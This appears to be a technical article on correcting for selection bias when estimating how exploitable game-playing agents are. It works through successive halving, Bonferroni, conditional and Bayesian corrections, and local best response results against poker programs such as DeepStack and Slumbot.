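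### Giving promising exploiters more games

When hands are expensive, the evaluator can drop weak exploiters early. One method, successive halving, gives every candidate a short test, discards about half and divides the next batch among the rest. With 20 exploiters and a budget of 200,000 hands, the schedule might be:

| Round | Exploiters | New hands each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
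| 2 | 10 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Final estimate | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

With AIVAT, the final interval is ±40 mbb/h. If each exploiter had played 10,000 hands instead, correcting for choosing the best of 20 exploiters would have widened the winner's interval to ±122 mbb/h.

The first round, though short, is unlikely to drop a much stronger exploiter. After 2,000 hands, the difference between two exploiters' average winnings has a standard error of 128 mbb/h. An exploiter that truly wins 300 mbb/h more than another has only a 1% chance of finishing behind it, and would have to finish behind ten others to be dropped. The round may well drop an exploiter that is slightly better than another by mistake, but this does little harm because the other is almost as good.

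The survivors' earlier results are biased upward, since luck helped them survive. The final estimate should therefore use only the last 40,000 hands.

### Corrections when new games are impossible

Sometimes the victim is no longer available, or the evaluator has only a published table. The simplest correction then is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error among the *K* candidates. The lower limit for each exploiter becomes

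estimate − *z* × standard error

where *z* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.025/*K*. It is 1.96 for one exploiter, 2.81 for ten, 3.02 for 20 and 3.48 for 100. All the limits then hold at once with probability at least 97.5%, even if the results are correlated, so the highest of them is a valid lower bound on exploitability.

A match planned around the Bonferroni correction needs many more hands. For corrected intervals of ±50 mbb/h, 20 exploiters would each need about 60,000 hands with AIVAT, or 1.2 million in total. Large values of *z* also rely on the extreme tails of the normal distribution, where the approximation may be inaccurate if a few all-in pots dominate the results.

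Conditional inference uses the size of the winner's lead. Suppose the winner's estimate is *X*, the runner-up's is *R*, and the estimates are independent. The winner came first only because its estimate was above *R*, so Andrews and colleagues treat it as a draw from a normal distribution with everything below *R* cut off. The lower limit is the true average μ that solves

[1 − Φ((*X* − μ)/*s*)]/[1 − Φ((*R* − μ)/*s*)] = 0.025

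The top of the fraction is the probability of an estimate above *X*, and the bottom is the probability of one above *R*. Replacing 0.025 with 0.5 gives an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

The table shows the results of these methods for the best of 20 exploiters, which has an estimate of 150 mbb/h and a standard error of 40.5. The hybrid method, also from Andrews and colleagues, first computes a very cautious interval that covers all the candidates at once, then applies conditional inference within it.

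| Method | Lower limit, runner-up at 30 mbb/h | Lower limit, runner-up at 130 mbb/h |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71 | 71 |
| Bonferroni | 28 | 28 |
| Conditional | 67 | −157 |
| Hybrid | 65 | 3 |

Conditional inference hardly changes the usual lower limit when there is a clear winner, but it gives a very low limit when the runner-up is close. In that case, an estimate just above the cutoff would be unsurprising even if the exploiter's true average were far below zero. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that such intervals can become infinitely long. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method unless the evaluator needs a guarantee for one particular winner.

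*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) reduces the conditional test to a rule that is easy to check by hand. The evaluator calculates a one-sided *p*-value for each exploiter, the probability of doing at least this well if it only breaks even. The winner's result is significant if its *p*-value is less than 0.025 times the next smallest. In the example, the winner's *p*-value is 0.0001. A runner-up at 30 mbb/h has a *p*-value of 0.23, which gives a threshold of 0.006, so the winner passes. A runner-up at 130 mbb/h has a *p*-value of 0.0007, which lowers the threshold to 0.00002, so the winner fails. Conditional inference can improve on Bonferroni only if some candidates are truly worse than break-even, which is common when exploiters attack a strong victim.

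Newer methods try to combine the advantages of both approaches. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) states that several older simultaneous methods give intervals of the same width however obvious the winner is, and proposes one that concentrates its precision around the winner. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness to the selection, which means a weaker candidate sometimes wins. It suggests using the method for the top models on leaderboards.

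Smith and Winkler prefer a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate toward what the evaluator expected beforehand. If the evaluator expects exploiters' true winnings to average zero with a standard deviation of 100 mbb/h, the estimate of 150 becomes

150 × 100²/(100² + 40.5²) = 129 mbb/h

This correction gives a sensible best guess if the expectation is right, but it depends heavily on that expectation. Andrews and colleagues tested a version that learns the expectation from the data, using estimates of economic mobility in American neighborhoods. In their simulations, the resulting 95% intervals covered the truth between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the region, so such intervals can't support a guaranteed lower bound.

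### Local best response in full

Lisý and Bowling's study of poker programs is a good test of how much selection matters in practice, because they published the results of every setting along with the best ones. Their exploiter, local best response, uses the victim's strategy to play a hand as follows:

1. It starts with equal probabilities for all the pairs of private cards the victim could hold.
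2. After each action by the victim, it multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the victim would take that action with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
3. On its own turn, it calculates the value of calling and of each available bet, on the assumption that nobody will bet again.
4. It chooses the option with the highest value, or folds if none is above zero.

Let *w* be its chance of winning if the hand goes to the end, and *c* the amount it must add to call. The value of calling is

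*w* × pot − (1 − *w*) × *c*

For a bet that adds *a* chips beyond the call, let *f* be the probability that the victim folds, and *w′* the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The value is

*f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w′* × (pot + *a*) − (1 − *w′*) × (*c* + *a*)]

For example, suppose the pot is 20 big blinds, there is no bet to call, and the exploiter has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 big blinds. If the exploiter bets 20, the victim folds 60% of the time, and when the victim calls, the exploiter wins only 20% of the time. The bet is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 20) = 8.8 big blinds, so the exploiter bets even though it will usually lose if called.

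Lisý and Bowling varied which bets the exploiter could make and in which of the four betting rounds it could make them. In the other rounds it always checked or called. The largest set had 56 betting options, from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in. The table gives the exploiter's winnings in mbb/h, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Actions open to the exploiter | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
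|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Fold or call, last two rounds | 1,006 ± 76 | 608 ± 61 | 496 ± 55 | |
| Also pot-sized and all-in bets, last two rounds | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
| The victim's own bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | | |
| 56 betting options, all rounds | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
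| 56 betting options, last two rounds | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

Local best response often won less when it had more actions to choose from. Against both versions of Hyperborean, it won less with 56 actions in every round than when it could only fold or call. Timbers and colleagues criticize it for this, since the larger set includes every action in the smaller one. It bets too early because it ignores what it could win later in the hand.

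The setting also changes which victim looks weaker. Slumbot lost more than Act1 when the exploiter could bet only in the last two rounds, but Act1 lost three times as much as Slumbot when the exploiter had 56 options in every round. Moravčík and colleagues write that Act1 is 1,300 mbb/h less exploitable by this measure, but the best results against the two programs differ by only 718 mbb/h.

The victims' main weakness was that their simplified versions of poker treated many similar hands as identical. Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 mbb/h to an exploiter that used only the bet sizes in Hyperborean's own simplified game, so unfamiliar bet sizes can't explain the loss.

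### Correcting the headline of 3,180

Lisý and Bowling's headline figure of 3,180 mbb/h is the lower end of their best result against Act1, 3,302 ± 122. They chose that result after seeing all four settings they tried, so it needs a correction for selection.

The standard error is 122/1.96, or 62 mbb/h. For four settings, a Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.50 and lowers the limit to 3,147. Correcting for all 21 entries in the table raises the multiplier to 3.04 and lowers the limit to 3,113. With 1,000 settings, the limit would be about 3,050, still four times the loss from always folding.

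Conditional inference leaves the estimate at 3,180 because the best setting beat the next one by 705 mbb/h, more than seven times the standard error of the difference. Andrews and colleagues got a similar result in the job training trial, where one site was so far ahead that their conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimated benefit by at most $3.

The smallest gap in the table between the two best settings against the same opponent is 114 mbb/h, for Hyperborean 2014. Even if those two settings were equally good, choosing the higher result would add only about 44 mbb/h on average. The effect is so large that this is only 1% of the reported figure.

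### Victims that local best response cannot beat

The error from using a weak exploiter can be much larger. Full Cards is the program with full card information but only a few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 mbb/h against it, while a full best response wins 90 mbb/h, so local best response fell 626 mbb/h short of the maximum.

With a few bet sizes outside the program's set, the exploiter won 1,849 instead of losing, not far below the 2,403 it won with 56 options. The program had been rounding such bets to the nearest size in its set. When the program chose randomly between nearby sizes instead, the exploiter still won 1,981 ± 224.

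Local best response lost to DeepStack in all four settings that Moravčík and colleagues tried, by 383 to 775 mbb/h. Their main table therefore gives a lower bound of zero on DeepStack's exploitability. They took the setting with the smallest loss, 383 ± 219 mbb/h, as the most effective and used it against two other versions of DeepStack that considered different bet sizes. Local best response lost to these by 479 ± 216 and 406 ± 218 mbb/h.

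This comparison reuses the −383, which Moravčík and colleagues chose because it was the highest of four results. That figure is probably a little too high, which makes the standard DeepStack look slightly easier to exploit than the other versions. All three results are well within each other's margins of error, so there is no evidence that one version is harder to exploit.

*OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result for a program trained by reinforcement learning (learning from the outcomes of its own games). Local best response lost to the program by more than 335 mbb/h over 40,000 hands. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the program flawless, but they describe its exploitability as low. The result doesn't establish low exploitability either, since the same exploiter also lost to Full Cards before being given more bet sizes.

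### Differences between training runs

A confidence interval calculated from an exploiter's games applies only to that trained exploiter. If the evaluator repeats the training with another random seed, the new exploiter's expected winnings may be higher or lower, and playing more hands with the first exploiter won't measure the difference.

Suppose the true winnings of exploiters from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 150 mbb/h, and each exploiter plays enough hands to measure its winnings with a standard error of 40 mbb/h. The measured winnings then have a standard deviation of √(150² + 40²) ≈ 155 mbb/h. Playing more hands per exploiter could reduce this only to 150 mbb/h.

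Variation between training runs is not a problem for a lower bound on one victim's exploitability, because the evaluator can train many exploiters, choose the best and play new games with it. But it matters when claiming that one victim is harder to exploit than another. With a single training run against each, the difference has a standard error of about 219 mbb/h, so a gap of up to 430 mbb/h could come from luck in training. Detecting a true gap of 200 mbb/h with 80% power would take about ten runs per victim.

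To estimate what a training method wins on average, the evaluator treats each run as one observation:

average ± *t* × (standard deviation of the run results)/√(number of runs)

The multiplier *t* is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. Three runs therefore give only a rough estimate of a method's performance unless their results are very close.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis with experiments on the fighting game Street Fighter, reports exploiters' success rates across three seeds, one of which was 0.91 ± 0.03. If the ± value is a standard deviation, the 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.84 to 0.98. If it is a standard error, the upper end would be above 1, so the normal approximation is not valid.

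Another result was 0.94 ± 0.00. With fewer than about 2,000 games per estimate, noise from the games alone would usually make three runs differ by more than that.

Training can also fail completely. When Timbers and colleagues attacked several saved versions of a chess program, their exploiter learned to beat the one saved after 50,000 training steps but not those saved after 100,000 or more. They think it never won any early games against the stronger versions and so had nothing to learn from. Three repeated runs gave similar results, so a single unlucky seed is probably not the explanation, but a different starting point might still have revealed a weakness.

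*VGC-Bench* tries to avoid this problem by starting its exploiters from an agent that already plays reasonably well. Starting several exploiters from different strategies would test more possibilities than repeating one setup with new seeds.

### How recent studies choose their exploiters

Recent studies range from fixing the exploiter's training in advance to reporting the best result they see. *NashPG* (2025) takes the fixed approach in its larger games, training a new exploiter for 10,000 updates against each saved version of the victim. If the study reports results for the exploiter after the last update, it doesn't need to correct for choosing among checkpoints. This method may miss stronger exploiters, which loosens the bound but doesn't inflate it.

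*Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which presents an agent called Solly for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trains a separate exploiter for each seat. Training several exploiters this way doesn't create selection bias if the study reports every seat, but reporting only the seat with the highest winnings would. An early version of Solly, trained for 10,000 steps, lost about 1.0 units per game on average to these exploiters.

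*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses the best of three exploiters in games with up to thousands of agents. Two use different reinforcement learning methods, and the third looks one step ahead using estimated values. Trying different methods is a good way to find a stronger exploiter. The paper averages its results over 1,000 episodes and calls the outcome a lower bound on exploitability.

Using the same episodes to choose the best exploiter and to measure its winnings can make the estimate too high. With three equally good exploiters and 1,000 independent episodes for each, the bias would be 0.85/√1,000, or 2.7%, of the standard deviation of one episode's winnings. That would hardly affect a large exploit, but it could turn a break-even result into a small positive one. Estimating the chosen exploiter's winnings from 1,000 new episodes would remove the bias.

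The result in *VGC-Bench* is the most open to bias, because it is the maximum over a whole training run. A peak of 100% over many games would still be strong evidence of a weakness, but a peak slightly above 50% could easily be luck. The evaluator should test that checkpoint in new games before claiming that it beats the victim.
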